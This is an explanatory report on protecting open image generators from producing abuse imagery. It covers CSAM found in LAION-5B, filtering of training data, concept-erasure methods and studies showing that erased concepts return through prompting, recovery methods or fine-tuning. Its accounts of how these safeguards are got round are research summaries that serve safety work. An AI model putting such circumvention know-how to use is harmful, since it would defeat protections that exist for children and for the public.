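In its transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025, Stability AI said it filtered training data with both its own and open-source NSFW classifiers and did not collect images from adult websites. It also said it had compared a subset of its current training data with lists of known CSAM from Thorn, a child safety nonprofit, and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, and found no matches. A British police unit tried and failed to produce CSAM with Stable Diffusion 3 before its release.

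These are the company's reports about its own models. The comparison covered only part of the data, and lists of known images cannot identify new ones. The police test is more direct evidence, but it applies to the model before release, not to versions that users later changed.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of the internet, reported that LAION's own filtering had missed real CSAM. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), by the group's chief technologist, describes a search of LAION-5B that combined four methods and did not require anyone to look at the images.

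Two of the methods used hashes, short codes computed from a file, to compare images with databases of known abuse material. A cryptographic hash changes completely if the file changes at all, so it identifies only exact copies. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stays similar when someone resizes or compresses a picture. Neither can identify an image that is not yet in the databases. To find new candidates, Thiel also used classifiers and nearest-neighbour queries, which look for images whose numerical descriptions are close to that of a given image.

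Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says that the researchers reported the links to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which confirmed matches where possible. The images came from many places, including mainstream social media and popular adult video sites.

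The search found more than 3,200 suspected images. Outside organisations validated roughly 1,000 of them, according to the Associated Press story carried by TRT World. Some of the others may have been flagged wrongly, and the methods could also have missed images that resembled nothing in the databases.

The 3,200 images made up only about one in 1.8 million of the roughly 5.8 billion entries, but finding them changed researchers' understanding of the problem. Researchers had thought that image generators produced abuse imagery only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from innocent pictures of children. According to *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023), the Stanford group considered it likely that the abuse images also contributed to what the models could produce, and noted that some victims appeared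 in the data several times.

Abuse images were present in LAION-5B, but how much they contributed to Stable Diffusion's ability to produce such imagery is much less certain. The developers trained the model on parts of the dataset, so some of the images may not have reached it. The study also does not compare a model trained with these images to one trained without them. Removing the images is necessary regardless, since they are illegal and record the abuse of real children, but a model trained without them may still be able to produce abuse imagery.

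LAION withdrew its datasets just before the Stanford report's publication, saying it had a zero-tolerance policy for illegal content. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing links that matched lists supplied by child protection organisations. LAION had earlier said it used "rigorous filters" before releasing its data. The report acknowledged those attempts but suggested LAION might have done better by consulting child safety experts sooner.

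Withdrawing LAION-5B could not affect the copies that other people already held. The dataset is a list of links, so each user downloads the pictures separately and no central organisation hosts them all. In a 404 Media article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Thiel said that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset possessed CSAM unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid it.

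### Why older versions remained in use

Stability AI replied to the Stanford report that it hosted only filtered versions of Stable Diffusion, and that its filters prevented unsafe content from reaching the models. The company makes the same claim on its current *Stable Safety* page for versions "developed exclusively by Stability AI". This excludes version 1, which it developed with LMU Munich and Runway.

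Stability AI's reply was about its own releases, but O'Brien and Hadero reported that an older version from 2022, which the company said it had not released, was still part of other applications. The Stanford report called it "the most popular model for generating explicit imagery". Many people already had it on their own machines. "We can't take that back," Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection told the reporters.

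Users could keep their copies of version 1 when version 2.0 appeared in late 2022, and they had ordinary reasons to do so. Version 2.0 was worse at drawing people, and its new text encoder required users to write prompts differently. The stricter filter gave anyone who wanted explicit pictures another reason to stay with version 1, so filtering had the least effect on the people most likely to misuse the model.

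### Which concept to remove

Even if everyone had switched, removing CSAM from the training data would not have been enough, because image generators can combine things they have learned separately. A model trained on pictures of giraffes and raincoats may draw a giraffe in a raincoat, even if no training image showed one. A model trained on pictures of children and adult pornography may be able to combine the two.

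The developer therefore has to remove at least one of the two ingredients. Creţu and colleagues describe this as removing a set of concepts $C'$ so that an unwanted concept $c$ becomes very difficult to generate. The concepts in $C'$ may be much broader than $c$, and the broader they are, the more capability the model loses.

The most drastic choice is to remove all images of people. An OpenAI team did this in 2021 for a model called GLIDE, which then could not draw people, even in harmless images. Few users would want an image generator with that limitation. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stability AI removed sexual content but kept images of children. The nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend keeping images of children out of any dataset that includes adult sexual content. Several large companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, have pledged to follow the two nonprofits' recommendations.

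Creţu and colleagues tested removing images of children from the training data. They considered "a person under 18" easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct", and nobody had yet measured whether this kind of filtering worked.

### Finding every picture of a child

They began by comparing more than 20 ways of automatically detecting children in pictures, including age estimation from faces, keyword searches of captions and general-purpose models that answer questions about pictures. They tested these on about 10,000 labelled pictures of people from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, and about 2,000 from LAION-Face, a subset of LAION's data containing faces.

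Checking each picture together with its caption worked best. On CC3M, the best method found 93.9% of the pictures showing a child, but it also flagged 35% of those that did not, so nearly two-thirds of the pictures it would discard contained no child. On LAION-Face, the best method found 92.4% with fewer false alarms, but the researchers estimated that running it on the whole collection, one picture at a time, would take 11,920 days and cost about $23,400.

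A detection rate of 94% would be excellent in many applications. For a filter, what matters is the number of pictures it misses, which is

$$N \times s \times (1 - r)$$

where $N$ is the size of the collection, $s$ the share of pictures that show a child and $r$ the detector's recall. For 2 billion pictures, a share of 7% and a recall of 94%, this comes to 2,000,000,000 × 0.07 × 0.06, or 8.4 million. Raising recall to 99% would still leave 1.4 million.

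### The glasses experiment

The researchers then trained Stable Diffusion's version 1 architecture from scratch on each collection, once before filtering and once after. The filter removed just over a quarter of each collection. They estimated that it left about 9,800 pictures of children from CC3M's original 2.3 million pictures, and about 519,000 from LAION-Face's original 34.3 million.

The researchers could not legally or ethically test whether the models would produce CSAM, so they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. "Child" was the concept they had filtered out, and "wearing glasses" stood in for the sexual content they had left in the data. They argued that glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether viewers take that person for a child. People recruited online rated how confident they were that each picture showed a child wearing glasses.

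The researchers used these ratings to estimate the chance $p$ that a single picture would succeed. They measured difficulty as the smallest number of independent attempts $n$ for which the chance of at least one success, $1 - (1-p)^n$, reaches at least 95%. If $p$ is 23%, for example, the difficulty is 12, because 11 attempts give a 94.4% chance and 12 give 95.7%.

Filtering had a clear effect on individual pictures. When the researchers used the same kind of prompts on the filtered models, raters' confidence fell by more than two points on a seven-point scale, and the children looked seven to eight years older on average. However, circumvention remained easy. It took between 7 and 12 attempts, depending on the training data and how the researchers chose the prompts, and a home computer can produce a picture in seconds.

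Fine-tuning the filtered models on pictures of children removed most of the remaining protection. The CC3M model then needed one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the LAION-Face model needed the same number, although the children still looked about three years older than in the unfiltered models' pictures. Filtering made no significant difference when the researchers adapted models to depict a particular individual, but only five raters from their own group judged those pictures. Private individuals are usually missing from the training data anyway, and users who want their likeness supply the photographs.

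### What the proxy can and cannot measure

Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods of filtering children out of training data give limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. Their experiment supports this well for the concept they tested. It is harder to judge how far the conclusion applies to CSAM, and the researchers acknowledge that a model's ability to produce that concept may differ from its ability to produce CSAM. Their pictures show faces and mostly clothed people, and putting glasses on a face is a smaller change than the one the filter is meant to prevent. They also counted a picture as a success even if a rater was only slightly confident about it.

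The experiment probably made filtering look more effective than it would be in practice, partly because the models were small by commercial standards. A larger collection contains more pictures that the same filter would miss, and a more capable model tends to combine concepts better. With the same prompts, the number of attempts needed fell from 12 for the smaller collection to 9 for the larger one, but two collections with different contents are weak evidence of a trend.

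Creţu and colleagues also removed images of children and kept sexual images, whereas Stability AI did the opposite for version 2.0. The study's figures therefore do not measure how well version 2.0 was protected. But a developer who removes sexual images faces the same two difficulties, because the classifier will miss some and users can supply others.

Filtering out children had side effects similar to those seen with people in version 2.0. The filtered LAION-Face model was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most pictures of playgrounds in a collection of faces include children. Filtered models drew older women when asked for a mother. A standard measure of overall image quality showed almost no significant change, so a developer relying on it could have missed these effects. Filters with fewer false alarms solved some of the problems but caused others. With CC3M, for instance,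 the less aggressive filter resulted in fewer successful images of playgrounds.

### Teaching a model what it never learned

All these filters were imperfect, which leaves open whether a perfect one would work. Creţu and colleagues found a way to test this using Sprigatito, a green cat Pokémon that appeared in a game released in November 2022. Stable Diffusion 1.4 came out that August, so its training data could not have contained the finished character. The model is therefore equivalent to one whose training data was perfectly filtered for Sprigatito.

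The researchers first asked the model for Sprigatito by name and with 20 different descriptions, but none of the pictures showed the character. After fine-tuning on pictures of Sprigatito, the model drew it wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. The name contains "gatito", Spanish for "kitten", which might have helped the model, so they repeated the experiment with the letters scrambled. The model succeeded in 85 of 100 attempts.

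A cartoon cat is much simpler than a photograph of a person, and only one researcher judged the pictures. Still, a model that could not draw the character at first came to draw it reliably, combined with an object it could already draw. Users could therefore add the concept to the model even though perfect filtering had prevented them from obtaining it by prompting.

Mostaque had said much the same in 2022, as a selling point. He told critics of version 2.0 that they could fine-tune it on explicit content themselves, and compared Stable Diffusion to a pizza base to which the community could add its own toppings. He argued that removing something from a trained model was difficult and that adding it was much easier. This is a good reason to filter before training, but it also means that filtering cannot stop users who have the weights from adding the content back.

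Creţu and colleagues express what a secure model would require as a condition on time:

$$t_1 + t_2 \times Q \ge t_{\max}$$

Here $t_1$ is the time needed to modify the model, $t_2$ the time needed to make and check one picture, $Q$ the number of attempts, and $t_{\max}$ a period long enough to count as secure, such as 20 years. A company that runs a closed model can aim for a very large $Q$ because most of its customers can only send prompts. For an open-weight model, $t_1$ would have to be close to the time needed to train a model from scratch. Existing methods for adapting Stable Diffusion take a tiny fraction of that time.

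The judgement that filtering offers "no protection" therefore applies only to determined users. Someone who only types prompts into a perfectly filtered model will not get the missing concept, as long as the model cannot assemble it from other concepts. Filtering also keeps people who don't want such images from seeing them by accident. Unlike the image filter, it does this in any software and without the user's cooperation.

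### Evidence from language models

Researchers working on language models have found filtering more durable in some areas. Casper and colleagues review several attempts to remove dangerous knowledge before training. In two of them, filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons. Another study found that filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. It is hard to explain why the results differ because developers often don't report how much data they removed or how much computation they spent on filtering.

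Based on the combined evidence, Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering out an entire field of science or engineering can produce a lasting safeguard that also holds up better when users fine-tune the model. They suggest that filtering out a narrow scientific topic, or simpler tendencies such as toxic language or a willingness to answer harmful requests, does not have this effect.

A plausible explanation is how much a user has to put back. Expertise in a field consists of many interdependent facts and methods, and a small dataset cannot supply them all. A tendency to use toxic language needs little new knowledge, because the model already has the vocabulary and grammar. The unwanted pictures in this report seem closer to toxic language than to expertise. A model that can draw people, skin, poses and lighting already has most of what an explicit picture requires, and the glasses and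 Sprigatito experiments both show how little further training can fill a gap of that kind. None of the studies compares images and text directly, so this remains an analogy.

A developer who wants a lasting filter for images would probably have to remove a much broader category of images than the unwanted ones, as OpenAI did when it removed people from GLIDE's training data. Casper and colleagues report a similar drawback for text, where one recent filter used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model but discarded many harmless documents. They also say it is unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering for the same effect.

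## Erasing concepts from a trained model

Concept erasure edits the weights of a trained model, so the developer does not have to retrain it from scratch. Some methods need only the name of the unwanted concept.

### Steering without changing the weights

Before researchers edited weights for this purpose, some tried to steer the picture while it was forming. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, extended classifier-free guidance. To the usual noise predictions for the prompt and the empty prompt, Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third, for a written description of unsafe content, and moves away from it:

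$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + s\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) - \gamma\bigr]$$

$$\gamma = \mu\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, u) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\bigr]$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $u$ the unsafe description, $s$ the guidance scale and $\mu$ the strength of the correction. In the earlier example, predictions of 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it gave 1.1 at a scale of 3. If the prediction for the unsafe description is 0.6 and $\mu$ is 1, then $\gamma$ is 0.4 and the result is 0.2 + 3 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.1, so the correction more than cancels the prompt's effect at that position.

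The software calculates $\mu$ for each position and sets it to zero where the prompt does not seem to lead towards unsafe content, so a harmless prompt should produce almost the same picture as it would without the correction. Schramowski and colleagues proposed four settings. In all but the strongest, the correction also starts a few steps late, after the picture's composition has taken shape. When a prompt led to nudity, the medium setting tended to produce a bikini, and the stronger ones produced something closer to a dress.

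The unsafe description is ordinary text that whoever runs the method can edit. By default, it lists 20 terms, including hate, violence, nudity, drug use and theft. The method depends on the model having learned what those things look like, so Schramowski and colleagues advised against removing all such material from the training data. Stability AI took the opposite approach in version 2.0 and tried to remove sexual content from the training data.

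Like the image filter, Safe Latent Diffusion is separate from the weights, so on a self-hosted machine it depends on the user's cooperation.

### Counting unsafe pictures

To test the method, Schramowski and colleagues built a dataset called Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), which later studies of erasure adopted. They searched Lexica, a site that collects prompts people have used with Stable Diffusion, for 26 keywords in seven categories, including hate, self-harm and sexual content. After removing duplicates, they had 4,703 prompts. An automatic test for toxic language flagged only 1.5% of them, so a list of forbidden words would have caught very few.

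The researchers generated ten pictures for each prompt and counted a picture as unsafe if either of two classifiers flagged it. NudeNet detects exposed body parts, and Q16 detects a wider range of inappropriate content. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced unsafe pictures 39% of the time. Putting the unsafe description in the negative prompt reduced this to 18%, and Safe Latent Diffusion reduced it to between 9% and 29%, depending on the setting. The researchers estimated Q16's false positive rate at roughly 9%, so many of the pictures still flagged at the most effective setting may have been harmless.

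In the same study, Stable Diffusion 2.0 produced unsafe pictures 40% of the time, about the same as version 1.4, although the share in the sexual category fell from 35% to 29%. Stability AI had filtered out only sexual material, so prompts about violence, hate and other subjects worked as well as before.

Unsafe pictures can also appear when nobody asks for them. Schramowski and colleagues combined a neutral phrase about the human body with the names of 50 countries in prompts. On average, 35% of the pictures contained nudity. For Japan the figure was over 75%, which the researchers traced to associations in the training data between Asian women and pornography. With guidance, the average fell to about 9% and Japan's figure to 12%.

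A safeguard could score perfectly on I2P by making every picture black, so researchers also measure how well the model still generates ordinary pictures. The most common measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. Software converts sets of generated pictures and real photographs into vectors, then measures how much the two sets differ in their average and spread. A lower FID is better. The CLIP score measures how well each picture matches its prompt. Researchers usually calculate both with captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

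Safe Latent Diffusion raised the FID from 14.43 to 18.76 at its strongest setting. In a survey, people rated the guided picture as equal or better in quality about 63% of the time. Schramowski and colleagues took this as a slight preference for the guided pictures, but the percentage includes ties, so it does not show a preference by itself.

### Erased Stable Diffusion

A team at Northeastern University and MIT put the same kind of steering into the weights. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, wanted an edited model that would be less likely to produce a picture the more strongly the original model associated that picture with the unwanted concept:

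$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights, $\theta$ for the edited ones, $x$ for a picture, $c$ for the concept and $\eta$ for the strength of the erasure. By Bayes' rule, $P(c \mid x)$ is proportional to $P(x \mid c) / P(x)$ when the concept is fixed. A diffusion model does not calculate these probabilities, but its noise predictions show which changes would make a picture more probable. The researchers could therefore turn the condition into a target for the noise prediction:

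$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\,\bigl[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\bigr]$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, and a prediction without $c$ is made without a prompt. The bracketed term is how much the concept shifts the prediction. Ordinary guidance adds a multiple of this shift, while the target subtracts it.

Suppose a developer wants to erase a painter's style. At one position, the original model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 when the prompt is the painter's name, a shift of 0.3. With $\eta = 1$, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The edited model starts as a copy of the original, so its first prediction for the name is also 0.5, and the squared error is (0.5 + 0.1)² = 0.36. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this error at every position and at many noise levels. With $\eta = 3$, the target would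 be 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, which would push the model away from the style much more strongly.

After training, a user asks for the painter with a guidance scale of 3. If the prediction without a prompt is still 0.2, guidance gives 0.2 + 3 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −0.7, compared with 1.1 for the original model. Guidance normally strengthens the requested style, but here it moves the image further from it.

The developer doesn't need any of the painter's pictures. The model being edited generates partly denoised pictures from the painter's name, and a frozen copy of the original model supplies the two predictions in the target. The method therefore takes far fewer resources than filtering the training data.

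The result depends on which weights the developer trains. The prompt influences the image through the cross-attention layers, so training only those layers mostly affects prompts that name the painter. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh this way, other painters' styles changed very little. Training the other layers instead removed features of his style from pictures in many styles. The researchers recommended the first method, ESD-x, for artists and the second, ESD-u, for nudity, which can appear even when the prompt does not mention it.

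In a small study, 13 participants saw five real works by an artist and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that another picture was by the same artist. Real works by the artist averaged 3.85, and imitations by the original Stable Diffusion averaged 3.21. Imitations averaged 1.12 after erasure with ESD-x, 2.00 with Safe Latent Diffusion, and 2.22 with a negative prompt.

To test the erasure of nudity, the researchers generated one picture for each I2P prompt. NudeNet found exposed body parts in 796 of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 417 from version 2.0 and 134 from version 1.4 after erasure. On this test, a short round of fine-tuning worked better than training from scratch on filtered data.

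Erasing objects was less reliable. The team made ten edited models, each missing one object, and used an image classifier to check their pictures. On average, the classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of pictures, down from 78.2%. It still recognised churches 54.2% of the time, partly because erasure had removed details such as crosses and left the buildings. Its average accuracy on the other nine objects also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%.

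Stronger erasure caused more of this damage. An $\eta$ of 1 removed 83% of the nudity and reduced accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%. An $\eta$ of 10 removed 92% and reduced accuracy by 34%.

### Unified Concept Editing

Several of the same researchers then found a way to edit a model without training it. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) changed only two kinds of matrix in the cross-attention layers. One turns each piece of the encoded text into a key, which determines where in the picture that piece has an effect. The other turns it into a value, which determines what that piece contributes there.

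To erase a painter, the developer changes these matrices so that the painter's name gives the same output as a neutral word such as "art". The developer also lists concepts whose outputs should stay the same. If $E$ is the set of concepts to edit, $P$ the set to preserve and $v_i^*$ the new output for concept $c_i$, the best matrix $W$ minimises

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert Wc_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert Wc_j - W_{\text{old}}\,c_j \rVert^2$$

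This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line to scattered points, and a formula gives the answer directly:

$$W = \Bigl(\sum_{E} v_i^* c_i^T + \sum_{P} W_{\text{old}}\,c_j c_j^T\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^T + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^T\Bigr)^{-1}$$

Erasing one concept can alter others whose encodings overlap with it. In a one-number version, let $W_{\text{old}}$ be 0.9 and let a painter's name have the encoding 1, so its output is 0.9. The developer wants to change that output to 0.3 while preserving the output for another painter. If the second painter's name also has the encoding 1, the formula gives (0.3 + 0.9) / (1 + 1) = 0.6, which leaves the first painter only half erased and changes the second painter's output by the same amount. Real encodings have hundreds of entries, so two names rarely match exactly, but related concepts still overlap, and the edit is a compromise between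 them.

The formula also requires the matrix in the second pair of brackets to have an inverse, which it may lack if the developer lists only a few concepts. *Empty SPACE* (2026) includes a third term in the objective that guarantees an inverse and helps to preserve other concepts. Its method applies the update repeatedly and produces a matrix with many zero entries.

The calculation takes less than a minute, so a developer can erase many concepts together. Gandikota and colleagues tested this with a list of 1,000 artists, erasing some and preserving the rest. After 100 erasures, the FID was 15.09, close to the original model's 14.49, although the model drew noticeably different pictures for the same prompts. After 500, the FID was 72.40, and the pictures no longer matched their prompts well. The limit therefore lies between 100 and 500 artists, at least for this method and this list.

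On nearly the same test of ten objects, Unified Concept Editing reduced recognition of the erased object to 2.6% and left the others unharmed. It reduced nudity by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u. Nudity can appear even when no word in the prompt refers to it, and editing how the model handles words has little effect in those cases.

Later methods erase concepts on a larger scale. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), MACE can precisely remove up to 100 concepts, and EMCID can make more than 1,000 changes to a model at once. Not all of these methods work on newer kinds of image generator. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes Unified Concept Editing as usable in any design with the same kind of cross-attention matrices. MACE cannot be applied to autoregressive generators, which build a picture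 piece by piece, because it trains a separate LoRA adapter for each concept and relies on a diffusion model's denoising schedule.

Published success rates are hard to compare between studies, so comparisons within one study are more reliable. In its own paper, ESD-u with $\eta = 1$ removed 83% of the nudity, but in the paper on Unified Concept Editing it removed only 64%, even though both papers used the I2P prompts and NudeNet. Quality scores also vary. The Erased Stable Diffusion paper reports an FID of 25.29 for Safe Latent Diffusion at its strongest setting, while Schramowski and colleagues reported 18.76.

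### Damage to other abilities

*Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) made such a comparison for nudity, testing 17 protected versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. It measured erasure with 200 I2P prompts closely related to nudity. For side effects, it used harmless prompts that combine several requirements, such as a green banana next to a brown dog. A model that draws bananas and dogs well can still fail this prompt by giving them the wrong colours or leaving one out.

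The table shows some of their results. The composition score averages eight skills, including colour, texture, counting and placing objects correctly, and each figure is the change from the original model.

| Version | Nudity erased | Change in composition score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0% | – | 17.87 |
| SPM | 59.0% | +0.4% | 18.04 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 93.0% | −10.5% | 17.96 |
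| Unified Concept Editing | 93.5% | +1.2% | 18.24 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% | 18.34 |
| ResAlign-u | 100% | −2.8% | 18.49 |
| SalUn | 100% | −48.2% | 22.97 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% | 73.11 |

Erased Stable Diffusion's composition score fell by a tenth, while its FID barely changed. Its score for colours fell by 27%, so a user who never asks for nudity might still get objects in the wrong colour, such as a brown banana.

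Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that strong erasure consistently weakens composition. The worst results fit this pattern. EraseDiff erased all the nudity but could hardly draw anything else, and it tended to put a generic figure in the middle of the picture whatever the prompt said. But ACE and ResAlign-u erased almost all the nudity while lowering the average score only a little, so the damage seems to depend on the method as much as on the strength of the erasure.

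Averages can also hide losses in individual skills. ACE's score for placing objects correctly fell by 31%, but gains in other skills offset the loss. Unified Concept Editing improved slightly overall, but on a second benchmark it was 24% worse at drawing two objects together. The researchers also removed the nudity from the nudity prompts and tested how well each model followed the harmless versions. Scores fell by 1.8% for Unified Concept Editing, 9.2% for Erased Stable Diffusion and 36.6% for MACE. Erasure can therefore affect ordinary pictures of people, as Stability AI's training-data filter did in version 2.0.

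### Whether the concept is gone

When someone asks an erased model for a painter's style and gets a plain landscape, the model may have lost the style itself or only the connection between the painter's name and the style. Diffusion models produce coherent pictures even from random strings of letters, so one would expect a sensible picture in either case.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) calls these two possibilities destruction and avoidance. Destruction makes the model unlikely to draw the concept, whatever method the user tries. Avoidance redirects the model when the concept's name appears but leaves its ability to draw the concept largely intact. The design of Unified Concept Editing and ESD-x suggests avoidance, since both change only the layers that bring in the text, not the ones that learned to draw brush strokes and colours.

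The researchers tested this with 13 harmless concepts, ten objects and three artistic styles, which they erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They prompted for each concept by name, then used a method designed to bring it back without changing any weights. The share of pictures showing the erased concept rose from 4.4% to 71.2% with Unified Concept Editing, from 3.6% to 65.9% with ESD-x, and from 1.0% to 31.8% with ESD-u. In earlier tests of Erased Stable Diffusion, the original model drew a nearly identical set of objects recognisably 78.2% of the time, so recovery was almost complete for Unified Concept Editing and ESD-x, which both edit cross-attention.

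These results contradict a 2023 claim by Gandikota and colleagues that Erased Stable Diffusion "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Two members of that team, Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, were also among the researchers who tested the method in 2025. Users cannot remove the erasure by switching to different software, and the concept appeared in fewer than 5% of pictures generated from a prompt alone. But someone determined to recover the concept can often do so, even without fine-tuning the model.

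Some methods withstood the same test much better. Gradient ascent directly trains the model to make the concept less likely, and the concept appeared in only 0.6% of its pictures. STEREO searches for ways of recovering the concept and trains the model against them, which resulted in a figure of 6.3%. Both methods made the model worse at depicting unrelated concepts, which a classifier recognised in about 52% of pictures, compared with 75% for Unified Concept Editing.

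The images a model produces in place of an erased concept also provide some evidence. Gradient ascent tended to produce the same substitute repeatedly, as if the prompt still guided the model towards the concept but led to the closest alternative. Erased Stable Diffusion produced varied images, which is more consistent with the concept's name having lost its meaning. The distinction isn't clear-cut, though, because several methods that seemed to have destroyed a concept in one test produced it in another. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several different tests before calling a concept erased.

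Tests that combine two safeguards give further evidence that erasure often breaks the link between words and pictures. In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) applied an erasure method called DUO to a model, then added guidance that steers images away from a written description of unsafe content. On difficult nudity prompts, one version of the DUO model avoided nudity 92.6% of the time without guidance. Adding Safe Latent Diffusion raised this only to 93.7%, and adding a newer guidance method, SAFREE, lowered it to 84.2%.

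This is likely because guidance works only if the model responds to the unsafe description, and erasure has trained it not to. When Shin and colleagues represented the unwanted concept with something other than ordinary words, Safe Latent Diffusion raised the figure to 97.9%. The erased model evidently still contained enough of the concept for guidance to steer away from it.

The paper's title is too broad for its results on violent content. Where erasure had been weakest, the model avoided violent content only 18.7% of the time, and adding Safe Latent Diffusion raised this to 58.0%. Where erasure had been strongest, adding it lowered the rate from 60.7% to 56.0%. The study covers only one erasure method, but it shows that a developer cannot assume two safeguards will protect better than one.

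Researchers also have not agreed on what counts as complete erasure. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also erase Edvard Munch's similar style, and vice versa. If related styles survive, a user may be able to use them to approximate the erased one, but removing them would take away styles that nobody objected to. Current methods do not let developers control precisely how far an erasure extends, and the 13 concepts in the study were all easier to define than violence or nudity.

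## Whether erasure survives further training

Fine-tuning an open-weight model changes its weights, which may bring back a concept that the developer had erased by editing them. This is called re-emergence, and it can happen unintentionally. Most people who fine-tune a model want pictures in a certain style or of a particular subject, such as their own dog, and are not trying to undo a safeguard.

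### The return of erased concepts after harmless fine-tuning

*Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) measured how often further training brings back erased concepts. The researchers erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 with seven methods: Erased Stable Diffusion, Unified Concept Editing, MACE, SalUn, EraseDiff, SDD and SHS. They then fine-tuned the erased models on harmless pictures that did not show the erased concept, as a company might do to improve a model for its customers.

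In four tasks, the researchers erased 100 celebrities, a comic-book superhero, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), and unsafe content, defined as self-harm, hate, violence and harassment. They checked the celebrities with a classifier, the superhero with a model that answers questions about pictures, the objects with CLIP, and the unsafe content with Q16.

The table shows the percentage of pictures from version 1.4 in which these tools found the erased concept, before and after the harmless fine-tuning.

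| Method | Celebrities | Superhero | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 10.0 | 0 → 35.5 | – |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
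| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

SDD has no figure for unsafe content because the erasure had already ruined the model's ability to draw anything.

With several methods, the erased celebrities and objects came back almost completely. EraseDiff had removed the objects nearly perfectly, but CLIP detected them in 99.5% of pictures after fine-tuning. The superhero returned less often, but those figures are uncertain by as much as 17 percentage points. MACE did better than most methods. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe a modest return for MACE on all four tasks, although its figure for objects fell slightly.

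Fine-tuning hardly changed Unified Concept Editing's results on any task. On unsafe content, however, 65% of its pictures were unsafe before fine-tuning, so there was little erasure to undo. SalUn also had little erasure to undo on objects and unsafe content.

Adding a LoRA adapter to a model edited with Unified Concept Editing produced no sign of the erased concept, and retraining all the weights brought back only a little of it. The researchers suggest that the erasure lasts because the method's formula maps a name directly to a broader term.

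That does not mean the method removes a concept more thoroughly, since Lu and colleagues recovered most of what it had erased without changing any weights. A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning on other subjects does not reverse the redirection of a name, so the edit survives along with the model's ability to draw the concept.

Erased concepts also appeared when the prompt asked for something else. In one case, researchers had erased cars but not aeroplanes, and the model drew a car when asked for an aeroplane. Unified Concept Editing, MACE, SDD and Erased Stable Diffusion each produced this kind of error on at least one task. A user could therefore come across an erased concept without prompting or fine-tuning for it.

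The study uses "unrelated" fairly narrowly. The fine-tuning pictures came from the same broad category as the erased concept, so models with some celebrities erased were fine-tuned on pictures of others. The results do not show that fine-tuning on landscapes would bring back a face. Suriyakumar and colleagues also note that they used standard academic tests, and that nobody yet knows how much re-emergence matters in models people actually use.

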